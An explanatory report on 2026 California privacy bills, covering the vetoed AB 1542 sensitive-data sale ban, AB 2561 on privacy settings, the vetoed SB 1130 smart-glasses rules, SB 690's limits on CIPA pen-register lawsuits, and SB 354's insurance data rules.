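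Another possible gap came from the ban's placement in the same section of the CCPA as the right to limit. That section excludes data that a business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics, and read literally, the exclusion would have applied to the ban too. The weather app could have argued that it used location only to choose a forecast. CalPrivacy might have replied that selling a movement history to a broker serves the purpose of learning about people, but the wording left room for a dispute.

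The bill's history gives some support to the governor's worry about unintended consequences. The version that the Senate committee considered in June had no exception for credit reporting. Lawmakers added one later, presumably because they had learned that the ban would have stopped a legitimate use. It could have stopped other legitimate uses too, especially since the list of sensitive data is so broad. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected in *AB 1542 (Ward) Sensitive Personal Information* (2026) that the bill recognized no legitimate purpose for selling sensitive data.

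Advertising groups made the argument about choice before Newsom did. The Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter asking for the veto, objected that the ban would apply even to people who had agreed to a sale. Other advertising associations told the Senate committee that the bill would abandon the system of notice and choice that voters approved in 2020. This may have been a legal threat as well as a policy argument, because the legislature can amend the voters' 2020 privacy law only in ways that further its purpose. The bill declared that it furthered that purpose.

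The bill's sponsors thought this choice protected few people. Consumer Reports' *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) accepted that businesses have good reasons to collect and use sensitive data, but said they shouldn't sell it "behind our backs". After the bill passed, Justin Brookman, the group's director of technology policy, listed stalking, identity theft and price discrimination among the harms such sales can cause. Assembly Member Christopher Ward, the bill's author, pointed to reports that federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, had bought location data to track and detain people.

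The sponsors have the stronger argument about present law. Under an opt-out rule, a business may sell the data of someone who has never heard of data brokers and so has made no decision about them. Newsom's concern about removing consumers from the decision is a good reason to prefer an opt-in rule to a ban, but a weak defense of the opt-out system his veto preserved.

In June, the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations argued for an opt-in rule as a compromise. Businesses would need express consent before any sale, which the associations said would leave control with consumers. Lawmakers kept the ban, and a governor can't rewrite a bill before signing it.

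Newsom might not have accepted an opt-in requirement either. In 2024 he vetoed AB 1949, which would have required consent before a business sold, shared, disclosed or used the personal information of anyone under 18. He praised that bill's aim too (Office of the Governor, *AB 1949 Veto Message*, 2024).

Enforcement would have cost the state relatively little. CalPrivacy estimated it would need one more attorney and one more IT specialist, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. Businesses that earn money from sensitive data would have lost much more in sales and advertising.

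By April, 36 organizations supported the bill, 14 opposed it and four opposed it unless amended, according to Mahoney's memo. Supporters included labor unions, immigrant groups and Equality California, an LGBTQ rights organization. InMarket, one of the four companies in the FTC cases, was among those seeking amendments.

The legislature could override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 4, above that threshold, but the Assembly's final vote was 44 to 19, ten short of the 54 votes needed.

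### States that do ban such sales

Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data outright. It also forbids companies to collect, process or share such data unless this is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, according to the Senate committee. AB 1542 had no equivalent to that second rule, so Maryland's law is considerably stricter than the bill Newsom rejected. (Legal 500 dates Maryland's ban to 2026, but Mahoney cites it as a 2024 law.)

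Maryland's ban weakens the claim that such a ban is unworkable, at least for national companies, which already have to identify sensitive data about Maryland residents and not sell it. It is too early to tell from Maryland how much a ban reduces harm, or whether people lose services they valued.

Several other states, including Connecticut, have a narrower ban on selling precise location data. Such a ban also removes the option to consent, so it would not fully answer Newsom's objection. But it would affect fewer businesses, and the FTC cases provide clear evidence of the problem. Ward had already tried something similar with AB 322, a bill against selling location data, which CalPrivacy's board supported in 2025.

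Californians can't count on a federal rule in place of the vetoed ban. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limiting data brokers' sales of sensitive information, including financial data and Social Security numbers, but it withdrew the proposal under President Trump.

### AB 2561: privacy settings that stay as users left them

AB 2561 prohibits an operating system or app from undoing a user's privacy setting without the user's consent. For instance, if someone turns off location access for a shopping app, a software update can't turn it back on without their permission.

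The law protects choices that users have actively made, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 privacy bills explained*. A person who never opens the settings menu therefore gains little. The exceptions include changes required by state or federal law or a court order. An app may also ask the user to agree to a change, so a company that keeps asking might still get the user's agreement.

The first version of the bill would have made operating systems and apps start with their most protective privacy setting, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2561* (2026). A coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed that version in TechNet's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the rule on default settings in April, according to the summary in the California Assembly's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026). The narrower bill passed the Senate 40 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026) records a final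 Assembly vote of 79 to 0.

AB 2561 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General will probably be its main enforcer, since WilmerHale found a new private right to sue only in SB 1119.

The unanimous votes make sense, since software that secretly reverses a customer's decision is hard to defend. AB 2561 also fits Newsom's stated view of AB 1542, because it protects the user's choice without dictating it. The rule on default settings would have done more for people who never choose their settings.

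### SB 1130: smart glasses that record

SB 1130 responded to the rapid spread of glasses with built-in cameras and microphones. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, sold more than 7 million pairs of its Meta smart glasses in 2025. The companies planned to raise production to almost 20 million by the end of 2026, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026).

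The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) had three main parts:

- **Recording.** A person could not use a wearable device to record someone in a part of a shop or office where that person reasonably expected privacy, such as a changing room, without their explicit consent.
- **Recording indicators.** From January 1, 2028, companies could not make or sell a wearable recording device in California unless it had a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert people nearby.
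- **Tampering.** Users could not disable that signal, and companies could not sell technology designed mainly for doing so.

Illegally recording someone or disabling a signal could have brought a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in county jail, or both. Knowingly violating the rules on products and tampering could have brought civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, and it did not make manufacturers liable just because a customer misused a device.

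Newsom objected that the bill's definition of a wearable recording device was too broad and could cover smartwatches and other common devices, according to *Newsom vetoes California bill on recording indicators*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune report.

The text supports his reading. The bill covered any device designed to be worn on the body that could record sound or video, or transmit it to another device or the internet. It excluded police body cameras, headsets that employers provide for work, traditional wireless headphones and assistive technology such as hearing aids. It did not exclude smartwatches, so from 2028 the many that can record a voice memo would have needed a prominent signal that they were recording. The debate had been mostly about glasses, and lawmakers could have excluded watches as they did headphones, though some people might welcome a signal on watches too.

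The governor also noted that California already bars people from recording others without consent in places generally considered private. This is a reasonable objection to the recording rule, since the state's eavesdropping law overlaps with it and even allows a higher fine, $2,500 for a first offense. But the indicator rule would have helped people notice a recording while it was happening, which existing law did not do.

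Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, told the Associated Press that the state should do whatever it can to protect people's privacy. Brookman of Consumer Reports argued that smart glasses need stronger rules because it is harder to notice someone recording with them than with a phone. His group had told lawmakers about a woman who realized during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing smart glasses. The technician said they were off, but the woman was still unnerved.

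TechNet, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, said California already had extensive laws against unlawful recording and that SB 1130 was the wrong approach. Meta responded to the veto by describing the benefits of its glasses, including a program that gives them to blinded veterans for help reading documents.

Meta's glasses already have a white light that flashes during recording, and the company says users can't turn it off. Its second-generation models also stop the camera if they detect that the light is covered. The indicator rule might therefore have required little change from Meta, as long as regulators considered its small light prominent enough. It would have mattered more for manufacturers that provide no signal.

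## Who can still sue over website tracking?

Website visitors can still sue when an outside company captures what they type or search for. From January 1, 2027, they can no longer use CIPA, the state's 1967 wiretapping law, to sue a private company whose site or app recorded only technical details, such as their internet address. SB 690 leaves those cases to the Attorney General and ends many that are already in court.

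### How a wiretapping law came to cover cookies

The legislature passed CIPA to stop people from tapping phone lines or recording calls without everyone's consent. Much of its wording isn't limited to telephones, and judges have applied it to newer technologies. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* that the wiretapping section covers internet communications.

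Most commercial websites send information about their visitors to other companies. *SB 690* (2026), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers, describes the main tools. A cookie is a small text file that a site stores in a browser to recognize that browser later. A pixel is a tiny, invisible image that sends information to a server when it loads. Session-replay software records how a visitor scrolls, moves the mouse and types. Many sites also auction advertising space while a page loads, and the auction can send a visitor's IP address, device type and location to dozens of companies.

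Plaintiffs compare the company that receives this information to an eavesdropper on a phone line, and the site's owner to someone who let the eavesdropper in. They rely on three sections of CIPA:

| Section | What it prohibits | Main difficulty for a plaintiff | Who can sue a private website or app from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 631 | Reading the contents of a communication in transit without consent, or helping someone do so | Showing that the tracker took contents, and took them in transit | The injured person |
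| 632 | Recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without everyone's consent | Showing that an online communication was confidential | The injured person |
| 638.51 | Using a pen register or trap-and-trace device without a court order | Persuading the judge that the section covers websites at all | Only the Attorney General |

An IP address is not "contents", but a search term can be. In a 2022 case about hospital websites, a federal judge counted page addresses containing words such as "colitis" as contents because they were part of what patients communicated to the hospital.

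A plaintiff with that kind of evidence can still lose under section 631. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for an eating disorder clinic whose site sent data to Meta, because Meta had not read or tried to read the data while it was in transit. He called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again.

Section 632 is harder to use because courts usually presume that people don't expect online messages to stay confidential. A company's promises can overcome that presumption. Flo, a period-tracking app, promised to keep users' health information private but sent some of it to Meta. A San Francisco jury found Meta liable in August 2025. Meta has appealed, and the judge has signaled that damages could reach $8 billion, according to CalMatters (2026).

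California added the much newer section 638.51 in 2015, mainly to guide police and judges on court orders for pen registers and trap-and-trace devices. A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone, and a trap-and-trace device recorded the numbers of incoming calls. Lawmakers did not discuss websites, but they defined a pen register as any "device or process" that records routing or addressing information. In 2023 a federal judge held in *Greenley v. Kochava* that software could be such a process.

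A small group of plaintiffs with the same attorney filed more than 50 pen-register class actions between November 2023 and mid-January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Web User-Tracking Lawsuits Find New Tack in Pen-Register Theory* (2024). The claims were easy to write because plaintiffs did not have to show that a tracker collected the contents of communications or sensitive data, or that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Plaintiffs also argued that a consent banner was no defense if the trackers started before the visitor could click on it, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) explains.

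Federal judges mostly let these cases proceed, while state judges mostly dismissed them. In *Shah v. Fandom*, a federal judge reasoned that people who reveal their IP address to a website have not necessarily agreed to reveal it to outside trackers. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical*, a state judge answered a similar claim by saying that the plaintiff had only described what happens whenever anyone visits any site. The committee found both readings reasonable but preferred the federal judges' view, because courts had applied the federal pen-register law to the internet before California copied it.

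### Why $5,000 attracts lawsuits

Under CIPA, plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without proving harm, or three times their actual damages if that is more. At $5,000 each, one violation for each of 1,000 affected site visitors comes to $5 million.

Plaintiffs often count more than one violation per visitor. Defense lawyer Usama Kahf told lawmakers that plaintiffs claim $5,000 for each outside company's cookie, for each visitor, in each session, according to Fisher Phillips' *Bill to Curb California Wiretapping Lawsuits Makes Progress* (2026). If 1,000 people each visited a site twice and it had three such cookies, the claim would be $30 million.

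These totals assume a class action, in which a court lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone affected. A person who sues alone claims far less, but a small company may still struggle to fight the suit. In May 2026 Gytahnna Loffgren learned that someone was suing her family's solar panel company for more than $35,000, equivalent to seven violations. The first lawyer she spoke to told her that most lawyers would want a $30,000 deposit, she said in KPBS's *Waves of lawsuits and internet tracking* (2026). Kahf put typical settlements below that, at $15,000 to $25,000.

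Suing costs much less than defending, because a lawyer can send nearly identical letters to many companies. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group that sponsored SB 690, described a lawyer working alone who targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, who was not a customer of any of the companies.

Kahf estimated that businesses had paid more than half a billion dollars in total, which would take 25,000 settlements at $20,000 each. He also estimated that plaintiffs send 10 to 15 demand letters or arbitration claims for each of 3,800 lawsuits, so roughly half of the targets would have had to pay to reach that total. That is possible, but the total is a rough estimate from one side, because most settlements are private and Kahf's firm defends businesses in these cases.

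Visitors may get little of this money. The Alliance cited an analysis of 64 healthcare class actions in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67 each.

### How many lawsuits are there?

The National Law Review, citing Reuters, reports more than 4,700 "digital wiretapping" lawsuits since 2022, about two-thirds of them with a pen-register claim. Many of these roughly 3,100 cases also include other claims, so SB 690 could completely end only some of them.

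The 4,700 figure probably comes from Fisher Phillips' *Wiretapping Litigation Map*, which uses the same term and starts with the *Javier* ruling in May 2022. The map covers privacy lawsuits nationwide over tracking in websites, apps and marketing emails, including suits not brought under CIPA. In July 2026 another law firm, Chamberlain Hrdlicka, put the total at more than 4,300, with roughly 3,300 in California. Kahf's figure that month was 3,800 CIPA suits in California, and the sources don't explain the difference.

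Senator Anna Caballero introduced SB 690 in February 2025. Her office's *Senator Caballero’s SB 690 Passed the California Legislature with bipartisan support* (2026) gives different figures, reporting that suits under section 638.51 grew from about 600 at that time to nearly 4,000. The Alliance gave lawmakers the same two figures but described them simply as lawsuits against California businesses. Goodwin describes the 4,000 as suits alleging any CIPA violation.

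Caballero's comparison of 600 cases with nearly 4,000 probably overstates the growth in pen-register cases. The later figure is more than two-thirds of the Reuters total and close to Kahf's count of *all* CIPA suits in California. The 600 must cover a narrower set of cases, because Fisher Phillips' *Top 5 Surprising Takeaways* reported more than 1,560 tracking lawsuits nationwide in early 2025. If 600 was right for pen-register cases and there are now about 3,100, they grew about fivefold, not almost sevenfold. Tracking lawsuits of all kinds roughly tripled over the same period.

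### What SB 690 changes

SB 690 amends section 637.2, the part of CIPA that lets injured people sue. Under the amendment, only the Attorney General may sue a "private actor" for a section 638.51 violation that allegedly arose on a website, online application or mobile app. The Attorney General can seek the same $5,000 per violation.

The tracking does not become legal. But according to Sidley's *Consumer Class Actions Update* (2026), the Attorney General has had the power to bring pen-register cases for more than a decade and has not used it, preferring the CCPA and other laws. Unless the Attorney General starts bringing these cases, the pen-register ban will have little effect online.

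The phrase "private actor" may exclude some of the organizations that lawmakers wanted to help. Caballero said public agencies should be able to run their websites without fear of a costly lawsuit, and the Alliance's list of defendants included the Los Angeles transit authority. Read literally, the law does not protect public agencies, which would have to rely on other defenses. The law might also not cover a pixel in a marketing email, if a court decides the tracking did not occur on a website or app.

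The 2025 version of SB 690 would have gone much further:

| | 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of CIPA affected | 631, 632 and 632.7 (mobile phone calls), plus the pen-register rules | Private lawsuits under 638.51 |
| Conduct covered | Any processing of personal information for a "commercial business purpose", online or offline | Conduct of private actors on websites and apps |
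| Does the conduct become legal under CIPA? | Yes | No |
| Who could sue over it under CIPA? | No one | The Attorney General |
| Pending lawsuits | Not covered, after an amendment in May 2025 | Covered if filed in the two years before January 1, 2027 |

The very broad definition of "commercial business purpose" included routine uses such as analytics and customer service, as well as any processing that consumers could opt out of under the CCPA. Since people can opt out of the sale of their data, selling it would have qualified. The committee warned that the exemption could protect a business that secretly recorded private conversations, as long as it had a commercial reason.

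That version passed the Senate 35 to 0 in June 2025 and then stalled in the Assembly for a year. Caballero agreed to the narrower text at a hearing on July 1, 2026. Both houses approved the final bill on August 28 with no votes against it, according to PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026).

### Can the legislature end lawsuits that people have already filed?

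SB 690 applies to any pending claim in a lawsuit filed within two years before January 1, 2027. A pen-register case filed in December 2024 can continue, but one filed in January 2025 cannot. If a lawsuit also includes a wiretapping claim, that claim can continue. The law does not reopen final judgments or completed settlements.

The two-year window starts only seven weeks before Caballero introduced the bill, so almost everyone affected sued while lawmakers were already considering a change. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that she defended the retroactivity clause by pointing to the growth in cases since then, many of them filed by four law firms. But senators had removed an earlier retroactivity clause in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Updates On CIPA Reform*, and lawmakers did not restore one until July 2026. Anyone who sued between those dates had some reason to think the bill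 would not affect their case.

Plaintiffs will probably argue that the legislature cannot take away claims they have already brought. Defendants can cite *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's*, a 2006 California Supreme Court decision about Proposition 64. That ballot measure limited private lawsuits under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The National Law Review explains that the court applied the limits to pending cases because the measure changed who could sue, not the legal consequences of what a business had done.

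SB 690 fits that reasoning well because it changes only who may sue. Unauthorized pen registers were illegal before the change and remain illegal. SB 690 also explicitly mentions pending claims, which Proposition 64 did not.

The organization that sued Mervyn's, a department store chain, did not claim to have been harmed itself. CIPA plaintiffs are seeking damages of their own, which may help them, because they could argue that a claim worth $5,000 or more is a kind of property. But their claim exists only by statute, and California courts have generally let the legislature withdraw such rights before a final judgment. Defendants therefore seem to have the stronger case, and an October article in the National Law Review also concludes that precedent supports the clause.

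Lawmakers wrote SB 690 so that the rest of it stands if a court strikes down the retroactivity clause. Older cases would then continue, but private plaintiffs still could not file new ones.

### Did small businesses need this law?

Supporters' best evidence came from small companies. Tami Goldsmith, who runs a heating and air conditioning business with her husband, told KPBS that a lawsuit sought $5,000 for each visit to their website. As far as she knew, the site collected only standard advertising statistics. The suit also named the company that provided her online booking service, which was able to settle.

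Supporters of SB 690 argued that the CCPA, not a wiretapping law, should govern ordinary website tracking. That argument is weaker for the plumbers and bakeries they cited. Most are too small for the CCPA to cover, so SB 690 removes private pen-register claims against them without leaving the CCPA to govern their tracking.

Meta, Amazon, Google and X also supported the bill, and the Alliance spent more than $234,000 lobbying for it in two quarters of 2026, CalMatters reported. The Alliance's founder, Andrew Kingman, is also general counsel of a coalition that Amazon, Meta and Google back. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports said large technology companies let smaller organizations speak for them because their own brands might be "too toxic" to put forward.

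Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, accepted that small businesses had a problem. Her group and others proposed protecting only companies below the CCPA's size thresholds, which would have left Meta open to lawsuits. That proposal fit the small-business argument more closely than the final law does. The Alliance objected that it left out the companies that supply analytics, security and payroll software, which it said would pass the cost of lawsuits on to their small customers.

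Opponents also doubted that the CCPA could replace private lawsuits. Oakland Privacy pointed out that when a shopper opts out at a store's website, the request does not necessarily reach every outside company with a tracker there. The site doesn't have to name those companies, and if a company ignores the rules, the shopper has to depend on the state to act.

The women's rights group UltraViolet and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition after Caballero removed the wiretapping provisions. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation acknowledged that the amendments had narrowed the bill considerably but still disliked taking away anyone's right to sue over privacy. She also worried that it could lead to larger rollbacks.

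SB 690 seems unlikely to weaken the Flo verdict, although some advocates feared it would. The jury decided the case under section 632, which the law does not change, and the plaintiffs sued in 2021, well before the two-year window.

The committee gave the most persuasive reason for accepting the final version. It saw little privacy harm in most pen-register cases and expected victims of serious surveillance to be able to sue under other laws. That reasoning holds up for someone whose medical searches reached an advertiser, but it is less convincing when trackers follow someone across many sites using only an IP address and device details, because this can reveal a lot about a person without capturing the contents of their communications.

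### What plaintiffs and courts have done since

Plaintiffs' lawyers began changing their claims before the law took effect. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, reported on October 1 that new lawsuits and demand letters relied on section 631, the federal Wiretap Act and California's law against unauthorized computer access. They also expect plaintiffs to rewrite pending pen-register claims as wiretapping claims. Section 631 is harder to satisfy, but some plaintiffs may take weak claims to arbitration, where defendants have fewer ways to seek penalties for such claims.

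Other plaintiffs accuse website operators of deception when a cookie banner doesn't work. In April 2026, for example, three people sued Ace Hardware, alleging that trackers kept running after visitors refused them, according to PPC Land. Judges have let most of these claims proceed past the first stage. Many companies added banners to protect themselves from CIPA lawsuits, but a faulty banner can now expose them to lawsuits.

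Lawyers disagree about how much SB 690 will achieve. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) predicts that it will resolve thousands of pending cases, while an article in the National Law Review questions whether it will meaningfully reduce abusive litigation. The bill may reduce lawsuits more than demand letters, so its measured effect depends partly on which are counted. The Assembly committee found that pen-register claims made up most of the recent lawsuits, but Kahf said most *current* abuse involved section 631. He described one man without a lawyer who had sent an estimated tens of thousands of demand letters in two months, mostly under that section.

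SB 690 does not take effect until January, and a state appeals court may first settle what a pen register is. National Law Review's *SB 690 PASSES* describes the court's tentative ruling in August in a case against the entertainment magazine *Variety*. The judges rejected the argument that section 638.51 covers only telephones, but they found the complaint inadequate. In their view, a pen register must capture information about where a communication is going, and a visitor's IP address shows where it came from.

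That reasoning would defeat many pen-register claims, although a tracker that collects IP addresses might fit the definition of a trap-and-trace device, which identifies the source of a communication. The ruling was still tentative on October 28, according to Finnegan's *California Court Considers CIPA’s Application To Online Tracking* (2026). The plaintiff sued *Variety* on January 23, 2025, so if the case is still pending on January 1, SB 690 will apply to his pen-register claim. A final ruling would matter for older lawsuits and for any case the Attorney General brings.

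In federal court, defendants also argue that plaintiffs have not suffered a concrete enough injury to sue. Holland & Knight (2026) found that judges have split on this since the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Popa v. Microsoft*. In *Drummer v. CoStar*, the Ninth Circuit is due to consider whether plaintiffs suing under section 638.51 meet this requirement.

In his signing message, Newsom wrote that CIPA's other old provisions were "also susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants" and urged lawmakers to address them in 2027. Kingman's coalition plans to seek changes to the wiretapping section too. The legislature could clarify what counts as "contents" and "in transit" without exempting every commercial use, but its last attempt to change that section stalled for a year. Newsom will have left office by the time another bill could pass, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

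## What must insurers do with personal data?

From July 1, 2028, insurers in California may not sell personal data and will need permission to share it for most purposes unrelated to insurance. People will also be able to find out exactly which companies received their data. SB 354, which Newsom signed on September 27, 2026, makes these changes and replaces a 1980 insurance privacy law. The state's Insurance Commissioner, not CalPrivacy, will enforce it.

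### Why the CCPA missed most insurance data

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law, requires financial companies, including insurers, to explain how they share customers' data and to let customers refuse some sharing with outside companies. The CCPA exempts data that this law covers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *California SB 354*, every state privacy law similarly exempts either the data or the whole company, so these laws don't cover most of the information insurers hold. The CCPA can still apply to other data, such as an insurer's records of people who browse its website but never ask for a policy.

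Insurers in California follow the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act instead. That act stays in force until SB 354 takes over. The Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 354* (2026) describes its main rules, under which an insurer or agent must:

- give applicants and policyholders a notice of its information practices;
- let people ask to see, correct or delete data about them;
- explain an "adverse underwriting decision", such as refusing coverage, and identify the information behind it;
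- get written permission before disclosing personal data, unless an exception applies.

The exceptions are broad. An insurer can disclose data for ordinary business functions, for research, and even for another company's marketing if the customer has had a chance to opt out.

Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that expanded the CCPA, required CalPrivacy to compare that law with insurance law and apply to insurers only the CCPA provisions that protect people better. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 354* (2026) called the result a "patchwork", with authority split between CalPrivacy and the Commissioner. The bill was meant to make insurance law stronger than the CCPA so that the Commissioner could take sole responsibility.

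### Who must comply

The law covers insurers, agents and brokers, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026). It also covers reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and surplus line insurers, which have no California license and sell coverage through special brokers. Service providers, such as companies that investigate claims, must follow the law in their insurance work. The state regulates more than 1,600 insurers, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Considers Sweeping Overhaul of Insurance Privacy Law* (2025).

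The law covers only insurance for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't apply to a company's own liability policy. It exempts title insurance, and it also exempts hospitals and doctors, which have their own privacy rules. It covers health insurers that the Commissioner licenses, but not managed care plans that California regulates under a separate law.

### Notices, collection and retention

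An insurer must send a stand-alone privacy notice within 21 days of first collecting someone's data, then a notice every year while the relationship lasts. Existing customers get the new notice when they renew. The notice must list the kinds of data the insurer holds, where the data comes from, why the insurer uses it and what kinds of companies receive it. If the insurer routinely sends data abroad, the notice must name the countries.

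Insurers may use data only as "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to an approved or disclosed purpose. The approved purposes include developing pricing models, testing underwriting algorithms and "customer lifetime value modeling", which estimates how much a customer will be worth to the company over time. An insurer could justify collecting a lot of data for those purposes, so the rule may limit collection less than it appears to.

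The same standard applies to how long insurers keep data. Each insurer needs a written retention schedule. From January 1, 2032, it must also review its records at least every three years and destroy or anonymize what it no longer needs. If an old computer system can't delete individual records, the insurer can keep them there until July 1, 2035, or longer if the system has no physical connection to an internet-connected network. Insurers don't have to delete claims histories or fraud records.

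### When an insurer needs permission to share data

| Purpose of sharing | Customer's choice |
|---|---|
| Quotes, underwriting, claims, fraud checks and legal demands | None, if the sharing is reasonably necessary |
| Marketing the insurer's own products, or other insurance and financial products to current customers | Can opt out |
| Marketing products offered jointly with a financial institution | Can opt out; insurer may share only name, contact address, age and basic account details |
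| Other sharing with affiliates (companies under common control) | Can opt out |
| Other marketing, outside research and any purpose not listed in the law | Insurer must get consent first |
| Sale for money or anything else of value | Not allowed, even with consent |

Insurers must ask for consent separately for each purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and people can withdraw consent later. An insurer can't raise someone's premium or deny a claim because of their privacy choices.

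SB 354's sale ban covers all personal information, while AB 1542, which Newsom vetoed on the same day, would have covered only sensitive information. Newsom objected that AB 1542 would remove consumers from the decision, and that objection could apply equally to SB 354. But SB 354 affects one industry, and its definition of a sale excludes exchanges with affiliates, joint marketing partners and companies that supply underwriting data, so insurers can continue many of their routine exchanges.

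The bill's binding text lets insurers use sensitive data, such as health information, to provide the product a customer requested. It also allows "other disclosed purposes" unless the customer opts out, although the bill's introduction says insurers will use such data only for the requested product. Sharing sensitive data for an unlisted purpose should still require consent, as it does for all personal data, so the opt-out probably matters most for an insurer's internal uses.

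### Contracts with service providers

An insurer's contract with a service provider must limit what the provider does with personal data and require it to:

- keep the data confidential and secure;
- report security incidents to the insurer and the Commissioner;
- delete the data when the work ends, unless the law requires it to keep them;
- hold its subcontractors to similar terms.

These requirements apply only to contracts that companies sign, amend or renew after July 1, 2028, so a long contract could remain exempt for years. The definition of a service provider also excludes companies that supply computing infrastructure or software and handle data at an insurer's direction. This gap is significant because supporters cited breaches at outside vendors as a reason for the bill. The insurer must still have its own security program.

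### The rights to see, correct and delete data

When someone asks to see their data, an insurer must acknowledge the request within five business days and answer it within 30 business days. It must provide a copy, say where the data came from, and name everyone who received it in the current year and the three calendar years before the request. The CCPA requires disclosure of only the categories of recipients.

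SB 354's right to deletion looks weaker than the CCPA's. Under the CCPA, a business must delete data unless an exception applies, and SB 923 extends this to data the business bought. Under SB 354, an insurer can refuse if there is "no specific factual or legal basis" for the deletion. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the person how to complain to the Commissioner. Another clause requires the insurer to have good cause to refuse, so it isn't clear how strong a reason the customer must have.

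### An example: from quote to claim

Suppose that in 2029 a driver asks an independent agent to arrange car insurance and life insurance.

1. **Quote.** The agent collects the driver's details and sends them to several insurers. The agent must explain this in a notice within 21 days and, if the driver asks, name every insurer that received the details.
2. **Application.** The life insurer asks the driver to authorize the release of medical records. The authorization can last no more than 30 months. The car insurer checks the driver's record and supplies a plug-in device that measures mileage.
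3. **Decision.** The life insurer charges more than its standard rate because of a diagnosis in the records. The driver can learn the reason and ask for a correction if the diagnosis is wrong. SB 354 does not expressly require the insurer to recalculate the price afterwards.
4. **During the policy.** The car insurer can use the mileage data to develop its pricing models without asking. It needs consent to give the data to a university for a general traffic study, and it can't sell the data to a data broker.
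5. **Claim.** The driver is injured in a crash that destroys the car. The car insurer can obtain medical records about the injury and share what is necessary to settle the claim. The driver can't use SB 354 to see the claim data until the claim ends. The rights to correct and delete data don't cover claim data, and the text sets no end to that exclusion.
6. **Salvage.** If the insurer takes ownership of the wreck, it must reset the car's systems to factory settings before selling it, unless damage or a hazard prevents this. It must also erase the mileage device when it gets it back, apart from data connected to the open claim.

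### Penalties and lawsuits

The Commissioner can investigate, hold a hearing and order a company to stop. If the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, the penalty is at least $5,000 per violation, up to a total of $1 million. A company that ignores the order can face a penalty of at least $15,000 per violation, or $50,000 if violations are a general business practice, and can lose its license.

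The $1 million cap makes the first penalty small for a large insurer. An insurer would reach the cap with 200 violations at $5,000 each. One that mishandled 10,000 requests would face at most $1 million, while the CCPA's ordinary maximum of $2,663 per violation would allow $26.6 million.

People can sue to enforce their rights to see and correct data or to get an explanation of an underwriting decision. They can also sue over an unlawful disclosure, but can recover only their actual losses. WilmerHale did not count SB 354 among the bills with a private right to sue, perhaps because the old act already allowed suits over access, correction and underwriting decisions. A court can make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, which may discourage people with small claims.

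### Do policyholders gain or lose compared with the CCPA?

Most policyholders should benefit, because SB 354 covers data that the CCPA exempts, as Legal 500 points out. The bill bans data sales that the CCPA would allow until the customer objected. It also applies to small insurance agencies, many of which fall below the CCPA's size thresholds.

The risk is that SB 354 overrides state consumer privacy laws "inconsistent" with it, except those on protected health information, without defining "inconsistent". If the CCPA gives someone a stronger right to deletion, for example, an insurer might argue that the two laws conflict, while the customer might argue that the insurer can obey both.

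Data breaches could produce the most serious dispute. The CCPA lets people sue over certain breaches, and its Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption does not block those suits. SB 354 requires insurers to secure their data but limits consumers' remedies for violations to those it lists, which do not include suits over breaches. An insurer could argue that its customers have lost the right to sue. Customers could respond that the legislature may amend the privacy law voters passed in 2020 only to further its purpose, and that taking away a right would not further it.

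Data brokers that must register with the state remain under the Delete Act, so people can still use DROP to reach them.

### What each side wanted

Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara, who sponsored the bill, argued that the drafters of the old law could not have anticipated how much data insurers now collect or how quickly they exchange it. Senator Monique Limón, the bill's author, pointed out that the law requires people to buy some kinds of insurance, so they can't keep their data to themselves. This is a good reason to hold insurers to stricter rules than ordinary shops. Lara's figures on data breaches are weaker evidence because they weren't specific to insurers.

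Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the Consumer Federation of California and Oakland Privacy supported the bill. Oakland Privacy cited General Motors' sharing of data with the analytics company LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which hurt some drivers' insurance. The group wanted insurers to get consent before sharing data within their corporate families, some of which include data brokers. The final law only requires insurers to let consumers opt out, but affiliates that receive an insurer's data must generally follow the same rules as the insurer, including the sale ban.

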